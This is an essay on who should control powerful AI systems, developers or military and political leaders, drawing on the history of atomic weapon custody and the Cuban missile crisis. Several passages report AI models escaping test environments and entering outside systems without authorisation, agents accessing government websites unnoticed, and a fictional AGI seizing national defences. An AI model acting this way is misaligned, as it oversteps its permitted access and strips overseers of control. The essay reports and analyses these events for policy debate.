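# Whether AI developers or military commanders should control a powerful AI system

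## What it means to control a powerful AI system, and the case for each controller

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few private companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments buy these models, armed forces use them, and officials increasingly treat them as a matter of national security. This has led to a dispute over whether final authority over a very powerful AI system should belong to the company that made it or to the state's military officers and the political leader they answer to.

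Both sides of the dispute assume that somebody can control the system at all. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed to this assumption in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published days after OpenAI's founding. If AI improves slowly, he argued, people will have many roughly equal systems that they can adjust until the systems cooperate, and then "we have to worry about who controls those AIs". The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others feared a "hard takeoff" instead, a very fast jump to abilities far beyond human ones. Who owns the system would then matter less, because the system may be beyond anyone's control.

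Alexander was weighing OpenAI's original plan to share its research with everyone so that no one could gain too much power from "sole possession of the only existing AI". He thought the drawback was that the most careless person in the world would always be the first to exploit what OpenAI shared. The leading American companies now keep their strongest models to themselves, which again raises the question of who holds them.

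### Four decisions

Control of an AI system is the power to decide whether to build it, release it, permit a given use of it, or shut it down. Different people can hold these powers. In the United States at the end of 2026, companies hold nearly all of the power to build, release and shut down AI systems, and they share the power over uses with their customers, including the government.

A company needs no federal licence to train or release a frontier model. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously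 Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump instead told agencies to design a voluntary scheme, in which a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, decides which models count as covered, with the help of a classified test of their hacking ability. By custom the director is a serving general or admiral, but the company still decides whether to release its model.

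There may be one exception. Mills (2026) reported in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it would need export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways to bypass the models' safety guardrails. Mills called this the first direct use of export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. If the account is right, this is the closest thing to a federal hold on release, though an export licence governs transfers to foreigners and does not restrict domestic release.

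Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expected the threat of a presidential veto to keep any new law modest, an outcome in line with his own preference for light regulation.

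Whether a particular use is permitted depends mostly on the contract. A developer writes a usage policy that sets out what customers may not do with its model. A government customer may want an "all lawful uses" clause, which makes the law the only limit. Anthropic and the Department of War, as the administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, went to court in 2026 after disagreeing over such terms. Outside the contract, legislators and courts determine what is lawful, and officers choose from day to day what to ask of the model.

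A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but not a copy on somebody else's. In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) explains that the bill followed a hack by an OpenAI model acting on its own. The bill has not become law.

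The administration has declined to take power over building and releasing AI, though it could have tried to, while fighting for more freedom to decide how AI is used. Whether "the government" controls AI in the United States therefore depends on which of these decisions is meant.

### Three candidates, and civilian control

The candidates for control are developers, commanders and heads of state. A developer here means a company that trains the most capable models, including the executives and board who make its decisions. A commander is a senior military officer with authority over forces. A head of state is the political leader at the top of the military chain of command, such as the US president.

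Commanders and heads of state are linked by civilian control, the principle in democracies that elected or appointed civilians make the final decisions on the use of force. The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and fund armies. Orders run from the president to the secretary of war, a civilian, and then to the generals and admirals who command forces in the field. An officer must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones, but has no authority to start or stop a war on personal judgement.

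This means the choice is rarely just between a company and a general. In a working democracy, a decision about AI that is taken from a company and given to "the military" goes to a president who acts through officers. Those officers still often have custody of a weapon, meaning physical possession as distinct from authority to order its use. They also decide a great deal within their orders, and they can advise, object or resign. A general has the final say only where civilians have delegated it, stopped paying attention or lost control.

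It is hard to find anyone in a democracy arguing that generals should decide alone, and the case for commanders is best read as a case for giving them custody and a strong voice. Ben Zweibelson (2026) asks for no more than this in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University Press. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in every useful domain, and he considers it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Yet he assigns the military profession the role of advising policymakers, companies and academics.

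### The case for and against developers

The argument for developers begins with their knowledge of the model. They trained it, have tested it more than anyone else, and can change it. Trump relied on a similar argument when he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. On 29 September 2026, he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they reveal. The accord creates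 no new legal duties.

Developers probably understand their systems better than anybody else, but that does not mean they understand them well. Zweibelson argues that engineers can find the broken part when a car's brakes fail, but no engineer can point to the numbers inside a model that caused a bad decision, because developers grow models through training and do not assemble them piece by piece. Events in 2026 partly support him. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounted that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the company confirmed but did not notice at the time.

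Another argument for developers is that a company commands no troops and runs no prisons, so a bad chief executive has fewer ways to hurt people than a bad president. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that every big new technology brings demands for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs, and he treats the present calls for state control as the latest example. This is a fair warning about motives, but it does not settle who should control AI, since governments did take control of nuclear weapons and few people wish they had left them to the market. The limits on a company's power also may not last if its product can do much of what soldiers and officials do now.

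Critics of developer control point out that nobody elected the developers. Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, an article for the Brookings Institution, wants assurance that AI labs will decide in the public interest and does not think self-regulation provides it. Görgen objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty.

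Developers also answer to investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that on the eve of the accord, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A board that believes both statements would find it hard to pursue that valuation while guarding against those risks. Basu also relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Other evidence suggests that developers' leaders are willing to put safety ahead of speed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been the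 industry's most vocal advocate of slowing down.

However, a developer that pauses for six months to work on safety may hand the lead to a competitor that does not. Ben Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, describes the result: company leaders say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say the race with China rules out stopping.

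### The case for and against commanders

Armed forces have long experience in handling dangerous things. They vet their people, guard their buildings, and run networks isolated from the public internet. Military law also holds officers personally accountable. An officer who neglects a duty or disobeys a lawful order can be court-martialed, but a chief executive who carelessly releases a system cannot. In the March 2025 essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Seth Herd expects national security thinkers to grasp what AGI means before politicians do, because he finds them more analytical and farsighted.

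He is less sure about how they would behave. Herd quotes Dave Kasten, who sees two kinds of people in American national security: cautious people who have "carefully managed deterrence for decades", and the kind who were responsible for Iran-Contra. In that 1980s scandal, White House staff, including two serving military officers, secretly sold arms to Iran and sent proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had refused to fund. Secrecy hid the operation from Congress as well as from the enemy. Secrecy also does not always stop thieves and leakers. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden took a large number of documents from the NSA.

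A deeper worry is that the military trains officers to beat an adversary, so they will naturally ask what happens if the other side gets a powerful AI system first. Zweibelson opens his essay with an imagined future in which the US government seizes the AI companies in 2027. Three years later, its AGI begs for full access to the country's defences, arguing that only an AGI can stop the Chinese one. The AGI takes control of the defences, the Chinese system responds within hours, and the two wreck almost all advanced technology on Earth. The story proves nothing about real officers, but it shows how fear of a rival could lead careful people to give up control of a powerful AI system.

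Officers also follow orders. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), ranked loyalty and obedience as the highest military virtues, and civilian control depends on them. An obedient general is unlikely to seize power but will carry out a reckless order if it is lawful. Commanders therefore offer much less protection against a bad president than against a bad officer under their command.

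### The case for and against heads of state

Unlike a chief executive or a general, an elected president has a mandate from voters, who can take it back. A president can also act on all the domestic developers at once, which Herd considers the main attraction of government control. Fewer groups building AGI would mean fewer chances for a reckless release and fewer people able to misuse the system. He adds that governments tend to be more patient than corporations, which seems plausible for a civil service but less so for a president two years from an election.

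The state would not need to own the companies. Herd believes that existing laws on the export of military technology give American officials plenty of leverage, and that the officials could begin with an informal visit to each laboratory.

Heads of state already hold a great deal of power, which counts against giving them control of AI as well. They command the army, direct the police and usually have the support of a large party. The first drawback of government control that Herd lists is the concentration of power in dangerous hands. The second is a more hostile race, because states with a history of distrust and war would then be competing directly. Until now, rulers who wanted to abuse their power have needed a great many people to go along with them. AI could reduce that number, which is why some fear an AI-enabled coup. Heads of state also have a limited mandate to control AI, because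 voters choose a president over prices, wars and personalities, rarely over the release of a model, and many heads of state never face a fair election. Herd reaches no verdict, calling government control alarming and possibly "the best of a bad set of options".

### Six points of comparison

Most of these arguments are predictions about how a type of person will behave with power, and they can be tested against history. An atomic stockpile can be compared with a chatbot, or a general with a board of directors, on six points.

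- Technical understanding: whether the controller knows what the system can do and how it fails. Noticing one's own failures before outsiders do is good evidence of it.
- Restraint: whether the controller has held back from building, releasing or using something when going ahead would have paid. A pledge counts for little until keeping it costs something.
- Incentives: what the controller stands to gain or lose, in money, votes, promotion or victory, and how far a rival's speed changes the sum.
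- Accountability: who can question, overrule, punish or remove the controller, and whether those people get the information in time to act.
- Security: how well the controller keeps thieves and spies away from the system, and keeps the system itself inside its limits.
- Difficulty of abuse: how many other people would have to cooperate before the controller could turn the system against the public, and how easily they could refuse. Accountability often arrives after the damage, whereas this is a matter of whether the controller could do the damage at all.

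The same arrangement can make a controller better by one criterion and worse by another. Guards and classification protect a model from foreign spies, but they also prevent journalists, judges and most members of Congress from examining it. Dividing control among many people makes abuse harder but gives thieves more ways to reach the model.

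## Scientists, officers and politicians in control of the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1962

The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for technologists and soldiers competing to control a decisive technology. The US Army ran the wartime Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, but civilian scientists designed the bomb. Their position in 1945 was roughly that of AI developers today. They understood the bomb better than anyone else, and many had firm views on what the government should do with it.

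### What the builders wanted

Germany surrendered in May 1945, which ended the fear of a German bomb that had drawn many scientists into the project. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton took this news to the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, one of the project's main research sites. Some colleagues there formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, to study the question for themselves.

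Franck, Hughes and colleagues finished *The Franck Report* (1945) on 11 June. They worried mainly about the world after the war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016), they thought a surprise attack on an already defeated Japan could make an arms race with the Soviet Union impossible to prevent. A Stanford University timeline quotes their warning of "a flying start toward an unlimited armaments race". They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to Japan before using it on civilians.

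The Franck Report correctly predicted an arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. A demonstration might not have prevented this, since the Soviet programme had begun before Hiroshima. Franck's group did not claim any right to decide. They wrote in the preamble, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy.

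Compton took the report to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and gave copies to Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The four men made up the government's scientific panel, and they disagreed with Franck. They could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008).

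In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to poll its scientists. Daniels gave them five options, and about 150 of the 250 voted (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*).

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
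| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could find support in these numbers. About 85% of the voters wanted something other than the most effective immediate military use, but about 87% chose options that allowed full use, at least if Japan still refused to surrender. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, because it could mean dropping a bomb over an empty bay or on a naval base with thousands of people in it.

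The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried to bypass the officials and appeal directly to Truman. He gathered 69 other signatures in Chicago for *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). The petition asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them, and then to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. According to a lesson by the public broadcaster WGBH, Groves had the petition classified and made sure that Truman did not see it. Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text online, found two later lists in the archives that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and in many cases noted when they left the project. He thinks officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

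The scientists could advise officials but could not block a decision. They were also divided, so officials could cite Oppenheimer for going ahead or Franck for waiting. Their message also had to pass through a general who did not want to deliver it.

President Truman had full legal authority over the bomb, but he may have had very little control of it until two cities had been destroyed. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* explains Wellerstein's argument that Truman hardly made a decision at all. He inherited a project that was running without his direction and was content to let subordinates manage it. His one real intervention was to support Secretary of War Henry Stimson in taking Kyoto off the target list, and even then he seems to have believed that Hiroshima was a military base. The second bomb, on Nagasaki, apparently surprised him, and the next day he ordered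 a stop to further atomic attacks unless he approved them. This is one historian's reading of a much-debated episode.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The scientists did much better after the war, when they could campaign in public. In the autumn of 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a part-time board. The bill allowed serving officers to sit on the board and to hold the top two executive posts, administrator and deputy administrator. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how scientists became political activists in this debate. To many of them, military control meant more of the arbitrary decisions and uncomprehending bureaucracy they had put up with during the war. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, thinks calling May-Johnson a "military" bill was not entirely fair, but the label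 stuck and the bill failed.

Congress instead passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time civilian members and a civilian general manager, and a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. It made the commission responsible for the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons, and for the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

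The military got much less than the May-Johnson bill had offered. A Military Liaison Committee could monitor the commission's work, and the commission had to consult it on all military applications. An officer would head the commission's Division of Military Application. The act also let the president direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces as he judged necessary for national defence. This proved to be the military's most important gain, because later presidents could transfer the bombs to the armed forces without asking Congress to change the law.

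The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 dealt with custody of the bomb much more than with authority to order an attack, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In practice, officers still could not use the bomb without custody of it.

Congress gave control of the bomb to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body that answered to the president, rather than to the soldiers who wanted it or the scientists who had built it. The commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run a public power company, and only one of the first five commissioners was a scientist. Oppenheimer and other experts advised them through a separate committee.

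### Truman's refusal

The Manhattan Project transferred its bombs to the commission in the last weeks of 1946. According to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), compiled by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), Truman was shocked when Lilienthal briefed him in April 1947. He learned that he had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent team to assemble them. The commission considered the number so sensitive that Lilienthal left it blank in the written report and said it aloud. This secrecy may have kept the number from Moscow, but it had also left Truman unaware of how few bombs he had.

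The commission's first argument for keeping the bombs was technical. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, believed the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. The bombs needed regular inspection, and he wanted it done by skilled people who might notice ways to improve the design. AI companies make much the same argument today about who should look after their models. The military answered that its people would never become competent with a weapon they could not handle. According to Wellerstein, secrecy rules kept officers from practising even with empty bomb casings unless they had passed a full FBI investigation.

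The dispute came to a head during the Berlin crisis. The Soviet Union blockaded the city's western sectors on 24 June 1948, and on 21 July Secretary of Defense James Forrestal formally asked Truman to give the military the entire stockpile. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Forrestal argued that divided control could cause confusion and delay during a surprise attack, and that crews needed to know the weapon before they used it in battle. He also argued that the military could store bombs nearer to where it would need them, and that its experience would help the designers. All the service chiefs supported his request, which did not include the right to start an atomic war.

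Forrestal's diary, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), records Lilienthal's reply that the bomb was not simply another weapon because it had the widest diplomatic implications. The secretary of the Air Force, Stuart Symington, then compared the bomb to goods that a company improves after hearing customers' complaints. Truman objected, telling him that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to kill "women and children and unarmed people".

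Two days later Truman refused. He gave four official reasons: public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements, and the world situation. In a public statement on 24 July (Truman Library, 1948), he added the constitutional argument that a free society "places the civil authority above the military power".

Truman had other reasons too. Wainstein's declassified study for the Pentagon, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, quotes him telling Forrestal a week before the meeting that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. The services were also fighting each other for money and missions, and in May Truman had given each of the chiefs a written reprimand. Forrestal noted that the president linked his refusal to the coming election and suggested revisiting the question afterwards.

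Truman's support for civilian control was more than a campaign position. In April 1949, after winning the election, he told the commission's scientific advisers that he still believed in it and that the matter would stay decided as long as he had anything to do with it. Wellerstein also quotes him saying privately, more than once, that he never wanted to order an atomic attack again. He kept the bombs from the military during a crisis, although it did him some political harm, and this is better evidence of restraint than any public statement. In September 1948 he tacitly approved a policy paper that left decisions on atomic attack to the president, an early form of the president's sole authority to launch.

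### How the military got the bombs anyway

Eleven years later, officers held most of the stockpile. Wainstein gives the numbers for each year.

| Year | Held by the commission | Held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
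| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

By early 1961, when Eisenhower left office, the military held about 90% of some 18,000 weapons, according to Wellerstein.

The first transfers were easy because the nuclear core in the bombs of the time was a separate capsule that a crew inserted before use. A president could therefore give the military everything except the core. On 14 June 1950, shortly before the Korean War began, Truman approved the transfer of 90 bombs without cores for training. By the end of July, 89 sets of non-nuclear parts were in Britain. The cores stayed in the United States with the commission, which could fly them out in an emergency.

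Truman first gave the military complete bombs on 6 April 1951, when he assigned nine to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, as his personal representative. They went to Guam in June. Gordon Dean, the commission's new chairman, learned of the request indirectly, and Truman had already decided by the time Dean reached the White House. Five days after assigning the bombs, Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea who had been publicly challenging his policy. Ross reports Wellerstein's view that the two decisions were part of an unspoken bargain, in which Truman showed the military some trust while removing an officer who would not accept civilian orders. The timing is suggestive, though evidence for an unspoken bargain is bound to be indirect.

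By this time the technical argument for leaving the bombs with the commission no longer held. The military had about 1,500 people trained to look after them. At one storage site, 11 commission employees worked with roughly 500 military personnel, who did most of the inspection and maintenance. The commission still had legal title to the bombs, but in March 1951 Dean himself said that its custody was an empty concept.

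Truman agreed in September 1952 that the military should have all the weapons stored abroad and as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". That standard set no obvious upper limit, and in 1953 the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons* asked for every completed weapon on similar grounds.

Eisenhower, a retired general, went much further than Truman in giving the military custody of nuclear weapons. In June 1953 he let it have nuclear cores on Guam and on aircraft carriers. In August 1955 he approved a much wider spread of weapons but left those above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's custodians therefore had to live on military bases and travel with the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that this slowed everything down, and the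 secretary of defense pointed out that a civilian aboard a warship could tip off a spy about its cargo.

The commission gave up custody of the weapons gradually. From February 1957 it used military officers as its custodians at all the dispersed sites, so its custody of the biggest bombs was mainly nominal. Two years later Eisenhower gave the military formal custody of every weapon outside the central reserve.

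Wellerstein finds no single decision that moved the bombs from civilian to military hands. He points to the growing Soviet threat, to later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and to new designs with the core sealed inside, which made it impractical to hold the core separately from the rest of the bomb. He does not think technology forced the change, because designers could have kept the core removable if civilian custody had been the priority.

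Civilian custody did not keep the number of bombs down. The commission was still in charge of production when the stockpile passed 12,000. The Army wanted far more. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin put its total requirement at 151,000 nuclear weapons, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense, although the Navy and Air Force chiefs said they were satisfied with the planned stockpile. Wellerstein suspects that giving the military early freedom to use the bombs could have led to disaster. This is plausible for the years when the Soviet Union could barely retaliate. However, officers held most of the weapons from 1958 and did not use them either, so civilian custody cannot fully explain why the bombs were not used.

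### Predelegation and locks

A surprise attack might kill the president or cut the telephone lines before he could give an order. Eisenhower therefore gave commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a policy known as predelegation. In 1956 he authorised their use in the air defence of the United States, and Wellerstein describes directives from 1957 that let field commanders use them in certain other situations without the president's explicit approval. The officers Eisenhower had in mind were more senior than the lieutenant-colonel Truman had worried about, but Truman's concern still applied.

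The argument for predelegation is that an enemy has less reason to strike first if killing the president will not prevent retaliation. But a commander who has lost contact with Washington may mistake a communications failure for a war, and the chance of such a mistake grows with the number of officers who have advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Any technology that seems to leave no time to ask a politician will create similar pressure to delegate, including an AI system that detects and responds to attacks in seconds.

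Eisenhower also approved a plan in April 1956 under which the commission would automatically hand over all its finished weapons if certain senior commanders declared a defence emergency. A practice alert the year before had revealed serious delays. In March 1960 a new agreement moved the power to order the transfer up from these commanders to the Joint Chiefs or higher authority.

The most worrying weapons by then were in Europe, where American troops guarded bombs meant for allied aircraft. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense, the rule was that nobody should be able to get at a weapon without permission except by "an act of force". But a few weapons could be kept on or in strike aircraft, ready for use. Members of the joint congressional committee who toured the bases in 1960 were alarmed at how little prevented an allied pilot from gaining access to an American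 bomb.

Engineers at the nuclear laboratories devised a lock, later known as the permissive action link, that is built into a weapon and keeps it from arming until somebody enters the right code. In June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. Other weapons got them over the years, though the Navy's submarine missiles went without them for decades.

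Before the lock, a politician who wanted to be sure that officers would not use a bomb had to keep it somewhere else, which made it slower to use in a war. The lock let officers hold the weapon while somebody else held the code. It did not settle who should have the code, and a commander with both the code and advance permission could still act alone. But it reduced the need to trust every guard and pilot. The lock came from the technologists, who had failed to influence the bomb's use by petition.

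### How far the analogy reaches

The most obvious difference between the bomb and frontier AI is that the government funded and owned the bomb, while companies fund and own frontier models. Companies ran many of the Manhattan Project's plants, but as contractors. Truman said in his 1948 statement that the country had to restrain private enterprise and keep atomic energy in public ownership until it understood the dangers better. When he or Eisenhower moved bombs from one agency to another, no shareholder lost anything. To control a frontier model, a president has to deal with the company that already owns it, through a contract, regulation or a state AI project of the kind some people now propose.

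The scientists of 1945 were in a much weaker position than AI developers are. They could argue, sign petitions or resign, but they did not own the bomb, so they could not withhold it or set terms for its use. They also had no financial stake in it. Their experience shows how governments treat expert employees, but it is a poor guide to how experts behave when they own the technology and stand to become very rich from it.

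The bomb also had one main use, and the government needed a decision about it only in the gravest emergency, so one person could plausibly make that decision. People use frontier models constantly, for tasks as different as writing software, answering medical questions and analysing intelligence. No president could approve each use, and a lock against dangerous uses would first have to recognise them. Whoever controls AI therefore has to rely mostly on general rules, which leave more room for argument about what they permit.

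Physical custody is also different. Officials could count bombs, and making another took rare material and enormous factories. A trained model is a file, so someone can steal a copy while the original stays in place. A company can let the military use a model over a network while keeping it on its own servers, an arrangement roughly parallel to the removable core. Once the military has its own copy, the company is closer to the position of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1957, with formal rights over something that others hold.

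The precedent is more useful for showing how control arrangements change over time. Civilian custody was strongest when the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, and it weakened as the Soviet Union caught up and speed became more valuable. AI developers and governments, by contrast, have had rivals from the start. Civilian custody also rested partly on the claim that nobody else could handle the bomb safely, which the military disproved within about three years by training its own people. A developer that claims control mainly because it understands its models best could lose the argument in the same way.

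## Whether officers are quicker to use force than politicians

Many people would hesitate to give military commanders control of a powerful AI system because they expect officers to use force sooner than civilians would. In the best-known case, generals urged a reluctant President Kennedy to attack Cuba during the missile crisis of October 1962. Political scientists have since compared officers and civilians in many other disputes.

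### October 1962

In mid-October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, on 19 October and secretly taped the meeting, which Naftali and Zelikow (2001) transcribe in *The Presidential Recordings*. The chiefs had agreed beforehand to recommend a massive surprise air strike on Cuban military targets, but they disagreed about an invasion. General Earle Wheeler of the Army said that combining a strike, a blockade and an invasion carried the lowest risk, while the chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, opposed invading.

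Kennedy was leaning towards a blockade. He expected the Soviet Union to answer an air strike by seizing West Berlin, which would leave him no reply except nuclear weapons. He called that "a hell of an alternative". He also thought the missiles added little to the danger, because the Soviet Union could already kill tens of millions of Americans. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force predicted that there would be no reprisal if the United States stood firm over Berlin. He said a blockade would "lead right into war" and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich".

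History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* argues that Kennedy had already made up his mind and met the chiefs only to tell them. But he asked them how soon a strike could be ready, so he had probably not ruled one out. He announced the blockade on 22 October.

Five days later the chiefs advised him to attack within 36 hours. According to an insider's account in Time, they planned 1,080 sorties on the first day and then an invasion, for which 180,000 troops had mobilised. There were already 162 nuclear warheads in Cuba, though the CIA believed that none had arrived. Some were for the Luna, a short-range rocket that Soviet forces could have fired at American troops as they landed. American analysts spotted Luna transporters on 25 October, but the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that policymakers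 learned only in 1992 that the warheads had been there too.

Kennedy knew no more about these warheads than the chiefs did, but he chose the safer course because he allowed for things going wrong. He told the chiefs that there was "no telling what the response would be". On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. LeMay had been wrong about the blockade. Nobody can know whether he was also wrong about the air strike, but the warheads make his advice look much more dangerous than it did at the time.

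However, politicians had caused the crisis. Khrushchev sent the missiles in secret, and Kennedy had backed a failed invasion of Cuba by exiles the year before. Kennedy favoured an air strike on the first day, and some of his civilian advisers, such as the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, kept arguing for one. When Kennedy briefed leaders of Congress on 22 October, Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright told him to invade. But one of the chiefs, General David Shoup of the Marines, asked how the United States could justify attacking Cuba over missiles when it had lived for months with a greater threat from Russia.

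Soviet officers both worsened the crisis and contained it. On 27 October, air defence officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. The same day, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat and failing equipment aboard the Soviet boats.

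Peace News compared the surviving accounts. Three Soviet officers agreed that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo and then changed his mind. He could not have fired it without the consent of the two other senior officers aboard. One of them was Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who calmed Savitsky down in the most famous account. According to the National Security Archive, Arkhipov played down both his own role and how close Savitsky had come to firing when he gave a talk in Moscow in 1997. He described a danger that arose after the submarine surfaced, when an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. He said the captain might have dived at once, and nobody would then have stopped to ask whether the plane had been shooting at them or around them.

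Savitsky and Arkhipov had much the same training and were under the same strain, so their profession does not explain why Savitsky moved to use the weapon and Arkhipov probably held him back. The rule that several officers had to agree gave Arkhipov the chance to object.

### Advice, veterans and military rule

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), the political scientist Richard Betts used case histories to compare what senior American officers and civilian officials recommended when presidents considered using force. Horowitz and Stam (2012) reanalysed his table of cases in a draft of *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*. Excluding field commanders, they found that senior officers were no more supportive than civilians of deploying troops or going to war, but were more willing to escalate a war once it had begun. Betts also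 found that military advice had the most influence when it opposed using force. A president who overrules generals eager for war looks prudent, but one who goes to war against their advice will take the blame for any defeat.

The cases are few and all come from one country in one period. Still, they are the most direct evidence on how officers behave when civilians have the final say, which is the arrangement a democracy would most likely use for AI.

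*Speak softly and carry a big stick?* (Gelpi and Feaver, 2002) argues that veterans' opinions on the use of force are closer to those of serving officers than to those of civilians who never served. It compares the share of veterans in the cabinet and Congress with the record of American disputes from 1816 to 1992. As the share of veterans rose, the United States became less likely to start a militarised dispute, meaning one in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. But when it did start one, it used more force.

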